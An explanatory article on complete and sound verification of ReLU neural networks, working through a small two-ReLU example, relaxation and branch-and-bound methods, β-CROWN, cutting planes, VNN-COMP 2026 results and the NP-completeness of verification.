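# Complete and sound verification of ReLU networks: run time across input regions

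## What does a complete and sound verifier decide?

Neural network verification means proving or disproving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them all one by one. A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights, the set and the requirement, and analyzes the whole set at once. People want verifiers mainly for uses where a rare wrong output could do serious harm. For example, in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) sought proofs about networks that tell an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close.

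### The network and the question

A ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually skips the ReLU. Complete verifiers exploit the fact that the ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network. A ReLU is active when it passes its value through and inactive when it outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to one affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A linear region is a part of the input space on which every ReLU keeps the same state. At the boundary between two linear regions, some ReLU switches state, so the slope of the output can change, but the output remains continuous.

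The input region is the set of inputs over which the requirement must hold. It is chosen by the user, unlike the linear regions, which are determined by the network's weights, and it can overlap a great many of them. Most input regions are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. When a box lets every coordinate move by at most ε from a given input, ε is its radius.

The property is the requirement on the network's outputs, usually written in this field as inequalities joined by "and" and "or". *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to reduce all such properties to whether a single number is above zero. If a weighted sum of the outputs has to exceed a number b, an added layer computes the sum minus b. If several inequalities must all hold, further layers take the smallest of the resulting numbers; if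 any one of them is enough, they take the largest. ReLUs can compute both, so the extended network is still a ReLU network. For example, an image classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The property "the label stays *cat*" means that the score for cat minus the highest of the other scores is above zero.

Write g(x) for that single number. The margin is the smallest value that g takes anywhere in the input region. If the margin is above zero, the property holds. If the margin is zero or negative, the property is violated, and any input in the region with g(x) at or below zero is a counterexample. A verifier needs only the sign of the margin, so it can often stop well before it knows the exact value. (Some authors, among them those of the paper *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), count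 g(x) = 0 as satisfying the property. The choice matters only when the margin is exactly zero.)

An instance consists of one network, one input region and one property, and its right answer is either "holds" or "violated". Much of the literature writes "unsat" for holds and "sat" for violated because the solver searches for a counterexample. A result of "sat" means that the conditions for a counterexample are satisfiable, so the property is violated.

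### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

g(x) = 1 + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The term x1 passes directly from input to output through a skip connection, and the network remains piecewise linear. The property to verify is g(x) > 0. The two ReLUs have four possible combinations of states, and all four occur.

| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Part of the plane | g(x) |
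|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right: x1 is the larger coordinate in size, and positive | 1 + x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 1 − x1 |
| active | inactive | top: x2 is the larger in size, and positive | 1 + x1 − (x1 + x2) = 1 − x2 |
| inactive | active | bottom: x2 is the larger in size, and negative | 1 + x1 − (x1 − x2) = 1 + x2 |
| inactive | inactive | left: x1 is the larger in size, and negative | 1 + x1 |

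The first row shows how the third column comes about. Both ReLUs are active when x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive, which means that x1 exceeds both −x2 and x2, and so exceeds |x2|. The other rows work the same way. In every row g(x) comes out as 1 minus the size of the larger coordinate, so the four cases fold into one formula:

g(x) = 1 − max(|x1|, |x2|)

The graph of g is a pyramid with its tip at height 1 above the origin. Each of its four faces lies above one of the four linear regions, which meet along the diagonals. The pyramid reaches height zero along the edges of the square with corners (±1, ±1).

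Now let the input region be the box of radius r around the origin, so that x1 and x2 each lie between −r and r. The larger coordinate has a maximum size of r, so the margin is 1 − r, and the property holds exactly when r is below 1. With r = 0.5, the margin is 0.5. With r = 1.2, the property is violated, and the input (1.1, 0) is one of many counterexamples, because there g = 1 + 1.1 − 1.1 − 1.1 = −0.1.

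We can read the verdict off a formula here because the table has only four rows. A network with hundreds of ReLUs would need one row for every combination of ReLU states that occurs, which is too many to write out in practice.

### Boxes around images, boxes of aircraft states

Researchers run verifiers on two kinds of input region. The first is a small box around an image. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tests 79 image classifiers, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for small colour photographs, on 100 images each. It checks each image for local robustness, which means that no change of at most ε = 0.012 to each pixel value alters the label. On a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, 0.012 is about three steps, which a person would hardly notice. The box is narrow in every dimension, but it has one dimension for each pixel value, or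 3,072 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels.

The other sort of input region has few dimensions and covers a wide range of inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then tried replacing the table with neural networks that take up less than three megabytes. The prototype that Katz and colleagues describe has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

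Under one of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks, a network must never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The input region for this property covers distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, all values of both angles, and speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Another property requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away on the left and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Such boxes have no central input of special interest, and their sides differ in length and unit, so no single radius describes their size. A few of the regions consist of more than one box. For example, one property allows the angle to the intruder to lie in either of two separate ranges.

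*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of a contest held annually since 2020. The organisers run many teams' verifiers on the same instances, using rented machines of equal cost. They publish each tool's result and run time on every instance, which makes VNN-COMP a main public source of timed runs, including runs on 186 ACAS Xu instances.

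### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it returns either "holds" or "violated" for every instance.

Neither soundness nor completeness implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but never reaches a verdict, while one that always answers "holds" reaches a verdict every time but is not sound. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also requires a complete solver's "violated" verdicts to be true, and it lists finishing after finitely many steps as a separate requirement. Papers use these terms differently, so each paper's definitions are worth checking. Bunel and colleagues, for example, call a method "unsound" when it can only show that some false properties are false.

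The two verdicts also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. A verifier that answers "violated" can return the counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network. When two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the organisers require the tool that reports a violation to produce such an input. A "holds" verdict on its own comes with nothing so short to check, so the user has to trust the soundness of the method and the program's arithmetic, since rounding errors can make a method that is sound in theory give wrong answers.

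Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute limits that the output cannot cross, but these limits may be too loose to show whether the property holds. *FAME* (2026) describes the result as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the verifier cannot prove it. In the small network, on the box of radius r, x1 is at least −r and each of the two ReLUs outputs at most 2r, so g(x) is at least 1 − r − 2r − 2r = 1 − 5r. This sound lower limit proves the property for every r below 0.2. At r = 0.5 the limit is −1.5, which is too low to prove the property, although the true margin is 0.5. The limit is loose because the calculation takes the worst value of each term separately, and no input produces all three at once. Where x1 equals −r, both ReLUs output zero. More computing time would not help, because the same sum would give the same answer.

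Whether a method of this kind settles an instance depends on the instance. One of the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple. It first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with computed limits, and returns "unknown" if both fail. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The winning entry, α,β-CROWN, combines such limits with a search that repeatedly splits the problem, and it settled 3,164.

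Testing on sampled inputs is weaker still at showing that a property holds. Any sampled input that violates the property is as good a counterexample as one found by a verifier, but if none does, the property could still fail elsewhere in the region. As Edsger Dijkstra put it, in a remark quoted by Bunel and colleagues, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Before anyone verified the ACAS Xu networks, engineers had certified such systems partly by running 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two simulated cases.

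For the small network, the property is violated on the box of radius 1.001, but the violating inputs fill only a thin frame, about 0.2% of the area. A tester who draws 100 random points from the box will miss the frame about four times in five, and will then see exactly what they would see on the box of radius 0.999, where the property holds. Sampling can do better by looking where failures seem likely. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entrant, samples the region, improves on the most promising points, and returns "holds" when the outputs it has found show no violation. Its developer calls those answers "high-confidence but unsound", which seems fair.

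### How long the answer takes

A sound and complete verifier would always distinguish the box of radius 0.999 from the box of radius 1.001. This is possible because a ReLU network has only finitely many combinations of ReLU states, and for each combination the question is a linear problem that standard methods solve in finitely many steps. Katz and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that their method is complete. The proof does not show that the number of steps is small, and because the problem is NP-complete, nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance.

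By König's definition, a sound and complete algorithm states the right verdict "when given sufficient resources". In practice, the person running the verifier decides what is sufficient by setting a cutoff time. A run that reaches the cutoff stops without a verdict and is called a timeout. A timeout leaves the user knowing no more than an incomplete verifier's "unknown" does, although a longer run of the complete verifier would eventually have produced the answer. Completeness guarantees that answer but sets no useful limit on how long it takes. On the ACAS Xu instances, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per instance so that all 186 would fit into six hours.

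## How does a verifier reach a definite answer?

Solving one linear problem for every combination of ReLU states would take far too long on a network of practical size. Verifiers do the same case analysis but skip most of the cases. They first look for ReLUs that stay in one state over the whole input region. Then they compute a lower bound on the margin for many combinations at once, and split the problem into cases only where this bound is too low to prove the property.

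The small network g(x) = 1 + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) can illustrate each step. Its margin is 0.4 on the box of radius 0.6 around the origin, so the property g(x) > 0 holds there, and a verifier has to prove this from the weights alone.

### Bounds on the input of each ReLU

A ReLU takes a number z and outputs y = max(0, z). The verifier computes two limits, l and u, such that z lies between l and u for every input in the region. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which works through the network one layer at a time. Each z is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a constant. To compute l, the method uses the lowest possible value of each earlier value with a positive weight and the highest possible value of each one with a negative weight. To compute u, it does the reverse. Then y lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and the method uses these limits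 to compute those of the next layer.

If l is zero or more, the ReLU is active over the whole region and y = z. If u is zero or less, the ReLU is inactive and y = 0. Either way the ReLU is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear formula. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable. It may still be active or inactive over the whole region, because the limits can be wider than the range of values z takes.

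In the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −1.2 to 1.2, so both ReLUs are unstable. If the box instead has x1 from 0.5 to 0.8 and x2 from −0.2 to 0.2, it avoids the diagonals, and both expressions lie between 0.3 and 1.0, so both ReLUs are active. The network then equals 1 − x1 on the whole box and its lowest value is 0.2, so no search is needed.

For ReLUs in the first layer, interval arithmetic on a box gives exact limits, because the input coordinates vary independently. In later layers the limits are usually too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores that two values computed from the same inputs seldom reach their extremes together. Linear programming gives tighter limits. It finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of variables that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The verifier writes the earlier layers as such inequalities and solves one linear program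 for l and another for u, which takes much longer than adding up intervals.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) combines the two methods. Its verifier starts with intervals and solves linear programs only for the ReLUs that the intervals leave unstable. It also stops working on a ReLU as soon as one limit settles its state, so a ReLU whose upper limit is negative needs no lower limit. The same limits can rule out labels at the output, because a label can never win if its highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score.

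In an experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, the verifier spent 3.44 seconds per image computing limits and 0.08 seconds on the search that followed. When it used linear programs from the start, the limits took 7.66 seconds and the search was no shorter. When it computed the limits over all valid images instead of the small box around each image, the average search time rose to 56 seconds and the average number of subproblems it examined rose from about 2 to about 650. These figures come from one network that was trained to be easy to prove robust, so they could differ for an ordinary classifier.

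### An exact encoding

The unstable ReLUs remain. A verifier can describe each of them exactly with one extra variable, a, which must be either 0 or 1, and four linear inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which is true anyway. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, the first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third is true anyway. So a = 0 describes the inactive state and a = 1 the active state, and no other pair of values for z and y satisfies the inequalities.

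Everything else in the network is already linear, so the result is a mixed-integer program, meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver that minimises g under these conditions finds the exact margin. The small network needs two binary variables, and their four settings correspond to its four linear regions. Stable ReLUs need no binary variable, which is one reason the limits matter.

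A verifier can hand the problem to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which must then search the settings of the binary variables. Like the purpose-built verifiers, the solver begins by dropping the requirement that these variables be whole numbers.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that a may take any value between 0 and 1. The variable then drops out of the problem, and for each unstable ReLU three inequalities remain:

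- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of y against z, a ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The third inequality keeps y on or below the straight line between these two endpoints, so the three inequalities together enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the true ReLU. The triangle also contains many points that no ReLU can produce, so the minimum margin over this larger set can be below the true minimum but never above it. Solving a single linear program gives this lower bound.

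Bunel and colleagues trace the triangle to Planet, a verifier that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017. Reluplex, published the same year, used the looser condition y ≤ u instead of the slanted line.

For the small network on the box of radius 0.6, l is −1.2 and u is 1.2, so the slanted line is y ≤ z/2 + 0.6. The network subtracts both ReLU outputs, so g is lowest when both are as high as the triangles allow:

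g(x) ≥ 1 + x1 − [(x1 + x2)/2 + 0.6] − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 0.6] = −0.2

The coordinates cancel. For a box of radius r, the same calculation gives a bound of 1 − 2r. The looser condition that Reluplex used would give 1 − 5r, which is −2 when r = 0.6.

A bound of −0.2 is too low to prove the property. It does not supply a counterexample either, because it comes from values that the network does not compute. At the origin, for example, the relaxation lets both ReLUs output 0.6, but in the network both output zero and g is 1. The error is largest at the bend, z = 0, where the triangle's height is −l · u / (u − l). Tighter limits make the triangle thinner and the bound better.

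### Branch and bound

When the bound is too low, the verifier divides the problem and bounds each part separately. This search is called branch and bound.

1. Attack. Look for an input in the region with g(x) at or below zero, usually by starting at some input and moving it repeatedly in the direction in which g falls fastest. If such an input turns up, the answer is "violated" and the search ends.
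2. Bound. Compute a lower bound on g for the current problem from a relaxation. If the bound is above zero, the property holds there, and the problem needs no more work.
3. Split. Otherwise divide the problem into two. Either take an unstable ReLU and treat its active and inactive states separately, or cut the range of one input coordinate in half.
4. Repeat these steps on the parts. When no open part is left, the answer is "holds".

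Each problem that the search bounds is a node in a tree. The original problem is the root, and the tree branches wherever the search splits a problem.

The general form of branch and bound described by Bunel and colleagues finds the exact minimum of g. It keeps the lowest value found so far as an upper bound and discards every part whose lower bound exceeds that upper bound. Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so the search can start with zero as the upper bound and discard any part with a positive lower bound, however far that bound lies below the part's true minimum.

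Splitting on ReLUs must end with a definite verdict. Each split fixes the state of one unstable ReLU, and none of the others can become unstable as a result, since a smaller set of inputs cannot produce a wider range of values. If the region starts with n unstable ReLUs, no branch of the tree can be more than n splits deep. At the end of such a branch every ReLU has a fixed state. There are no triangles left, so g is an affine function of the input, and the fixed states are linear conditions on the input. A linear program can then have only three outcomes:

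- No input meets all the conditions. That combination of states never occurs in the region, and the search can drop it.
- The minimum is above zero. The property holds for this combination.
- The minimum is zero or negative. The point where it occurs is a real input, and the network really outputs that value there, so it is a counterexample.

Each of the three settles the question. There are finitely many combinations, so the search either finds a counterexample or rules one out in every branch. The argument depends on a bounding method that accounts for the conditions from earlier splits, and some fast methods do not.

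### Seven nodes for the small network

The box of radius 0.6 contains no counterexample, so the attack finds none. The root has a bound of −0.2, so the search splits on the first ReLU.

In the active half, y equals x1 + x2, so g(x) = 1 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2). The second ReLU's input still ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, because the corners (0.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6) lie on the dividing line and belong to both halves. Its triangle is therefore unchanged, and the bound becomes 0.4 − (x1 + x2)/2, whose minimum is again −0.2, at the corner (0.6, 0.6). In the inactive half, the bound is 0.4 + (x1 + x2)/2, whose minimum is also −0.2, at the opposite corner (−0.6, −0.6).

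The first split achieves nothing because the original relaxation allowed −0.2 at every point of the box. Fixing the first ReLU removes the most error near the bend, where its triangle was highest. At the corner (0.6, 0.6), the triangle had no height, so fixing that ReLU removes no error there, and the second ReLU's error remains. The search has to split both halves again.

| Node | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Lower bound on g | With r = 0.6 |
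|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | 1 − 2r | −0.2 |
| 2 | active | open | 1 − 2r | −0.2 |
| 3 | inactive | open | 1 − 2r | −0.2 |
| 4 | active | active | 1 − r | 0.4 |
| 5 | active | inactive | 1 − r | 0.4 |
| 6 | inactive | active | 1 − r | 0.4 |
| 7 | inactive | inactive | 1 − r | 0.4 |

The bounds at all four final nodes are above zero, so the property holds. The proof took seven nodes. Splits that leave the bound unchanged are common in larger searches too, and there is no way to know in advance whether the next split will help.

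Cutting the input instead shrinks both triangles at once. If x1 runs only from 0 to 0.6, both sums range from −0.6 to 1.2, and the bound rises to exactly 0. By symmetry the other half also gives 0, which is just short of a proof. Cutting x2 as well leaves four square boxes. In each, one ReLU is stable, the other's input ranges only from −0.6 to 0.6, and the bound is 0.1. This search also visits seven nodes, although its first cut did improve the bound.

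Bunel and colleagues give two advantages of input splits. The splits are easy to apply, since each part is again an ordinary box and is never empty. They also tighten the limits in every layer, whereas a split on a ReLU may not tighten those in the layers before it. Input splits work very well for networks with a few inputs, but an image has thousands of coordinates, and halving the range of one pixel hardly changes anything. The ReLUs offer many more places to split, and some of them affect the output strongly.

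Input splitting also has a weaker guarantee. The bounds become accurate as the boxes shrink, so the search ends whenever the margin is clearly positive or negative. If the margin is exactly zero, the search may never end, because the boxes around the critical input can keep having slightly negative bounds, unless the attack happens to find that input.

Most of the skill is in choosing which ReLU to split. BaBSR, a method from Bunel and colleagues, roughly estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the bound, then splits the one with the highest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, takes the few best candidates from such a list, computes the bounds that would result from splitting each, and picks the one with the best result. Planet had no rule for preferring one ReLU over another.

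### Repairing assignments and following sets

Reluplex searches directly for a counterexample by assigning a value to every variable in the network and then repairing any inconsistencies. It uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs, to keep the linear conditions satisfied, and temporarily allows the value assigned to a ReLU's output to differ from the one its input implies.

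On the small network with radius 0.6, a run could start with every variable at zero. A counterexample must have g ≤ 0, but g is 1, so the simplex step raises the first ReLU's output to 1. Its input is still 0, so the output should be 0. The algorithm then sets the input to 1, which requires x1 = x2 = 0.5. This makes g equal to 0.5, so the simplex step raises the second ReLU's output to 0.5 while its input is still 0. To repair the second ReLU, x1 has to exceed x2 by 0.5. Since x1 is at most 0.6, the sum x1 + x2 can then be at most 0.7, and the first ReLU's input and output no longer match.

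Such repairs can repeat in a cycle. Reluplex therefore counts how often it has repaired each ReLU, and when a count passes a limit, it splits the problem into that ReLU's active and inactive cases. In the worst case it splits every ReLU, leaving only linear problems. Bunel and colleagues accordingly classify it as a form of branch and bound, with the repairs as the attack and dropping the ReLU conditions as the relaxation. Planet assigns states to the ReLUs directly and checks after each assignment whether any input can still satisfy all the conditions. Both tools also analyse failed combinations of states to avoid repeating them elsewhere in the search.

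Geometric path enumeration follows whole sets of inputs through the network, starting with the input region. It applies the weights of the first layer to the entire set. If the set contains both positive and negative values of z at a ReLU, the algorithm cuts the set at z = 0, replaces the negative values with zero, and continues with both parts. In the small network, the first ReLU cuts the box along one diagonal and the second cuts it along the other, which leaves four triangles. On each triangle g ranges from 0.4 to 1, so it never reaches zero.

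The usual representation for this purpose is the star set, which consists of a polytope (a shape with flat sides) in the input space and an affine map from its points to the current layer's values. A layer's weights change only the map, and a cut adds one inequality to the polytope. Both operations are exact, so the final sets contain precisely the outputs the network can produce.

Pure enumeration visits every combination of states that can occur, and no others. On the small network, it would produce four sets even for a tiny box around the origin, where a single relaxation is enough for a proof. nnenum, the best-known tool of this kind, therefore adds overapproximation. According to the developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, it uses several levels of abstraction and falls back on the exact method when needed, so it remains complete. It therefore has a bounding step and a splitting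 step, as branch and bound does, and differs from it mostly in its data structures.

### Fast bounds on graphics processors

A search that solves a linear program at every node takes seconds per node on a mid-sized network. The strongest current tools replace the linear program with linear bound propagation. CROWN, the standard method of this type, works backwards from the output.

For each unstable ReLU, CROWN uses two straight lines. The upper line is the slanted side of the triangle. The lower line is y ≥ α · z, with a slope α that may be anything from 0 to 1. The output g is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs. Where the weight is positive, the method puts in the lower line, and where it is negative, the upper line. What remains is a lower bound on g in terms of the inputs to those ReLUs, which are themselves weighted sums of the outputs one layer earlier. The method repeats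 the substitution until only the network's own inputs are left:

g(x) ≥ w · x + c

On a box with centre x0 and radius ε, the lowest value of the right-hand side is w · x0 + c − ε · (|w1| + |w2| + …), since each coordinate can be set to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. The same kind of calculation gave 1 − 2r for the small network. It did not involve α, because both ReLUs have negative weights.

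All of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly and for many subproblems at once. Linear programming solvers, by contrast, are hard to run on GPUs. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust the slopes step by step to raise the bound and stop at any point.

Plain CROWN ignores the conditions that come from splits. After a split that fixes a ReLU as active, CROWN replaces that ReLU with y = z but still minimises over the whole box, including the inputs where z is negative. This makes no difference to the small network's four final bounds, which are 0.4 either way, but in general it loosens the bounds and can make the search incomplete.

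Suppose two ReLUs in a network have the inputs x1 − 0.5 and −x1 − 0.5, and the search has fixed both as active. No input satisfies both conditions, because x1 would have to be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5. If the formula for g in this case is −0.5, plain CROWN gives a bound of −0.5. The search may then have no ReLU left to split and no counterexample to find, so it cannot settle the case even though the case is empty.

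β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, repairs this with Lagrange multipliers, also known as dual variables. For a split that requires z ≥ 0, the method subtracts β · z from g, where β is zero or positive. On every input that meets the condition this can only lower the value. So the minimum of the changed function over the whole box is still a safe lower bound for the subproblem. On inputs that break the condition, z is negative, and the subtraction raises the value, which keeps those inputs from dragging the bound down. For a split that requires z ≤ 0, the method adds β · z instead. The tool then looks for the values of β that give the highest bound.

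In the empty case above, with the same β for both conditions, the bound becomes

−0.5 − β · (x1 − 0.5) − β · (−x1 − 0.5) = −0.5 + β

This bound grows without limit as β grows. It is positive for any β above 0.5, so the search can discard the case. Linear programming theory guarantees that the bound can rise without limit whenever no point satisfies a case's conditions. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. They also show that the best α and β give exactly the linear program's bound, as long as the limits l and u for each ReLU stay fixed. β-CROWN can tighten those limits during the same optimisation, so its bounds are sometimes better than the linear program's.

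In experiments, the faster bounds greatly reduced run time. Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties on each of three classifiers of small colour photographs, with a one-hour cutoff. On the network they call Base, BaBSR with linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches, and it timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches, and it timed out on 6%. BaBSR therefore took 2.3 seconds per branch, while β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond. The BaBSR figures come from its own developers, so different hardware may account for part of this gap, but hardly for a factor of 5,000.

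Writing a special search had helped less. MIPplanet, which passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, timed out on 68% of the properties for Base but on 46% and 40% for the other two networks. BaBSR, a special search that uses linear programs, timed out on 49% and 39% for those two. The split conditions made a clear difference. Fast-and-Complete, a GPU tool that uses CROWN without them, averaged 695 seconds on Base and timed out on 17% of its properties.

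### Cutting planes

A relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it allows combinations of neuron values that cannot occur. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes some of these combinations without removing any that can occur. Mixed-integer solvers have long generated and used such cuts. GCP-CROWN uses a solver's cuts in bound propagation on the GPU. This works well on small networks, but on a large one the solver may not return any cuts before the time limit.

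In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) take cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, makes use of every subproblem that the verifier has already closed. Suppose that the property holds whenever ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. A counterexample, if there is one, must then have at least one of them active, which in terms of the binary variables means

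a1 + a3 ≥ 1

An ordinary search discards this result when it moves to another branch. As a cut, the inequality applies throughout the tree and can raise the bound even where the search has split on neither ReLU. It removes combinations that real inputs can produce, but only ones in which the verifier has already ruled out a counterexample.

A cut that names k ReLUs excludes one in 2^k of the possible combinations, so leaving out one ReLU doubles the number excluded. BICCOS therefore tests whether a closed subproblem would still close with fewer fixed states. Before the main search, it also grows many shallow trees to collect cuts. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS solves more instances than other leading verifiers on a wide range of benchmarks, including image networks too large for cuts from a mixed-integer solver.

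The idea is similar to how Reluplex and Planet learn from infeasible branches. It is central to NeuralSAT, another current tool, which derives a rule about ReLU states whenever a branch closes. Later branches must satisfy that rule.

### Which methods do best in 2026

α,β-CROWN brings most of these parts together: optimised slopes, split conditions as dual variables, cuts from both sources, and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. It won VNN-COMP 2026 with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, PyRAT third with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the year before, the best tools use linear bound propagation on GPUs inside branch and bound. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write over two months, also combines fast bounds with a GPU search.

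The points reflect how many instances a tool settles more than how fast it is. On each of 24 benchmarks, a tool earns up to 100 points in proportion to the best result, and every right answer within the cutoff counts the same. A wrong answer loses fifteen times what a right one earns. nnenum, which runs without a GPU, finished eleventh with 489.3 points, but it entered only about half of the benchmarks and lost points for answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against path enumeration itself. The evidence for GPU branch and bound is stronger, because the top tools did well on nearly all the benchmarks.

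### What the run time consists of

For all of these methods the run time breaks down in roughly the same way:

run time = set-up + (number of nodes × cost per node) − time saved by parallel processing

Set-up is everything before the search: starting the program, loading the network, trying a first attack and computing the first limits for every ReLU. Ladner and colleagues measured part of it by running each tool on trivial networks. The shortest times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT, with α,β-CROWN at 5.6. On an easy instance, set-up can take nearly the whole run time. In the digit experiment of Tjeng and colleagues, computing the first limits took 3.44 of 3.52 seconds, and the solver explored no nodes on at least half of the images.

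A tighter bound or a more careful choice of split closes branches sooner, so the verifier visits fewer nodes but spends longer on each. Wang and colleagues' results for β-CROWN with two splitting rules show this trade-off. On their Base network, filtered smart branching cut the average number of branches by 59%, from 510,000 to 208,000, but cut the time by only 48%, from 226 to 118 seconds, because each branch took about a quarter longer. On their Deep network, the same change cut the average from 205 branches to 41 but saved less than half a second out of six, so most of the time must have gone into set-up.

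Parallel processing helps only when several nodes are waiting. A GPU processes the small network's seven nodes in three rounds: the root, then its two halves together, then the four final cases together. Near the root, even a powerful GPU has few nodes to process at once, but a tree with thousands of open branches can use the GPU's full capacity in every round.

For a given tool and network, bound propagation multiplies matrices of about the same size at every node, whatever the input region. Set-up time and time per node therefore vary little between regions, and large differences in run time come mainly from the number of nodes.

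## How long can verification take in the worst case?

For a region with 50 unstable ReLUs, a complete verifier could have to search 2^50 cases, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Good bounds usually close most branches long before the search gets that large, but nobody has proved that they always will. Complexity theory implies that no algorithm, known or not yet invented, can solve every ReLU verification problem quickly unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

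### Finding a violation and proving that there is none

"Quickly" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of N, the number of bits needed to write down the instance. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other question in NP. Researchers know thousands of NP-complete questions and have found no polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Most believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

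Deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete. Deciding whether the property holds on the whole region is the same problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged, which makes it coNP-complete. Either verdict can take a very long time to reach. If a verifier found every existing counterexample within a known polynomial time limit, a run that passed the limit without finding one would prove that the property holds, and P would equal NP.

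A counterexample is a short proof that a property is violated. If every property that holds also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most experts doubt. So some properties that hold probably have no short proof, whatever tool one uses.

Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result together with Reluplex in 2017. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange accepted the result but found gaps in the proof. They repaired the proof more fully in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

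One gap was in the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, but inputs are real numbers, and a real number can take any amount of space to write down. Their proof didn't show that whenever a counterexample exists, a short one exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of ReLU states as the certificate. The list takes one bit per ReLU, and fixing the states turns the question into a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so a short counterexample exists whenever any does.

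### A Boolean formula written in ReLUs

The other half of the proof shows that a fast verifier could solve 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes the logic as follows:

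- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
- and(y1, …, ym) = y1 + … + ym

If all three literals are 0, "or" outputs 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the value inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so "or" outputs 1. With m clauses, the final sum reaches m only when every clause is true. If the property to verify is that the sum stays below m, a counterexample made of zeros and ones is a satisfying assignment.

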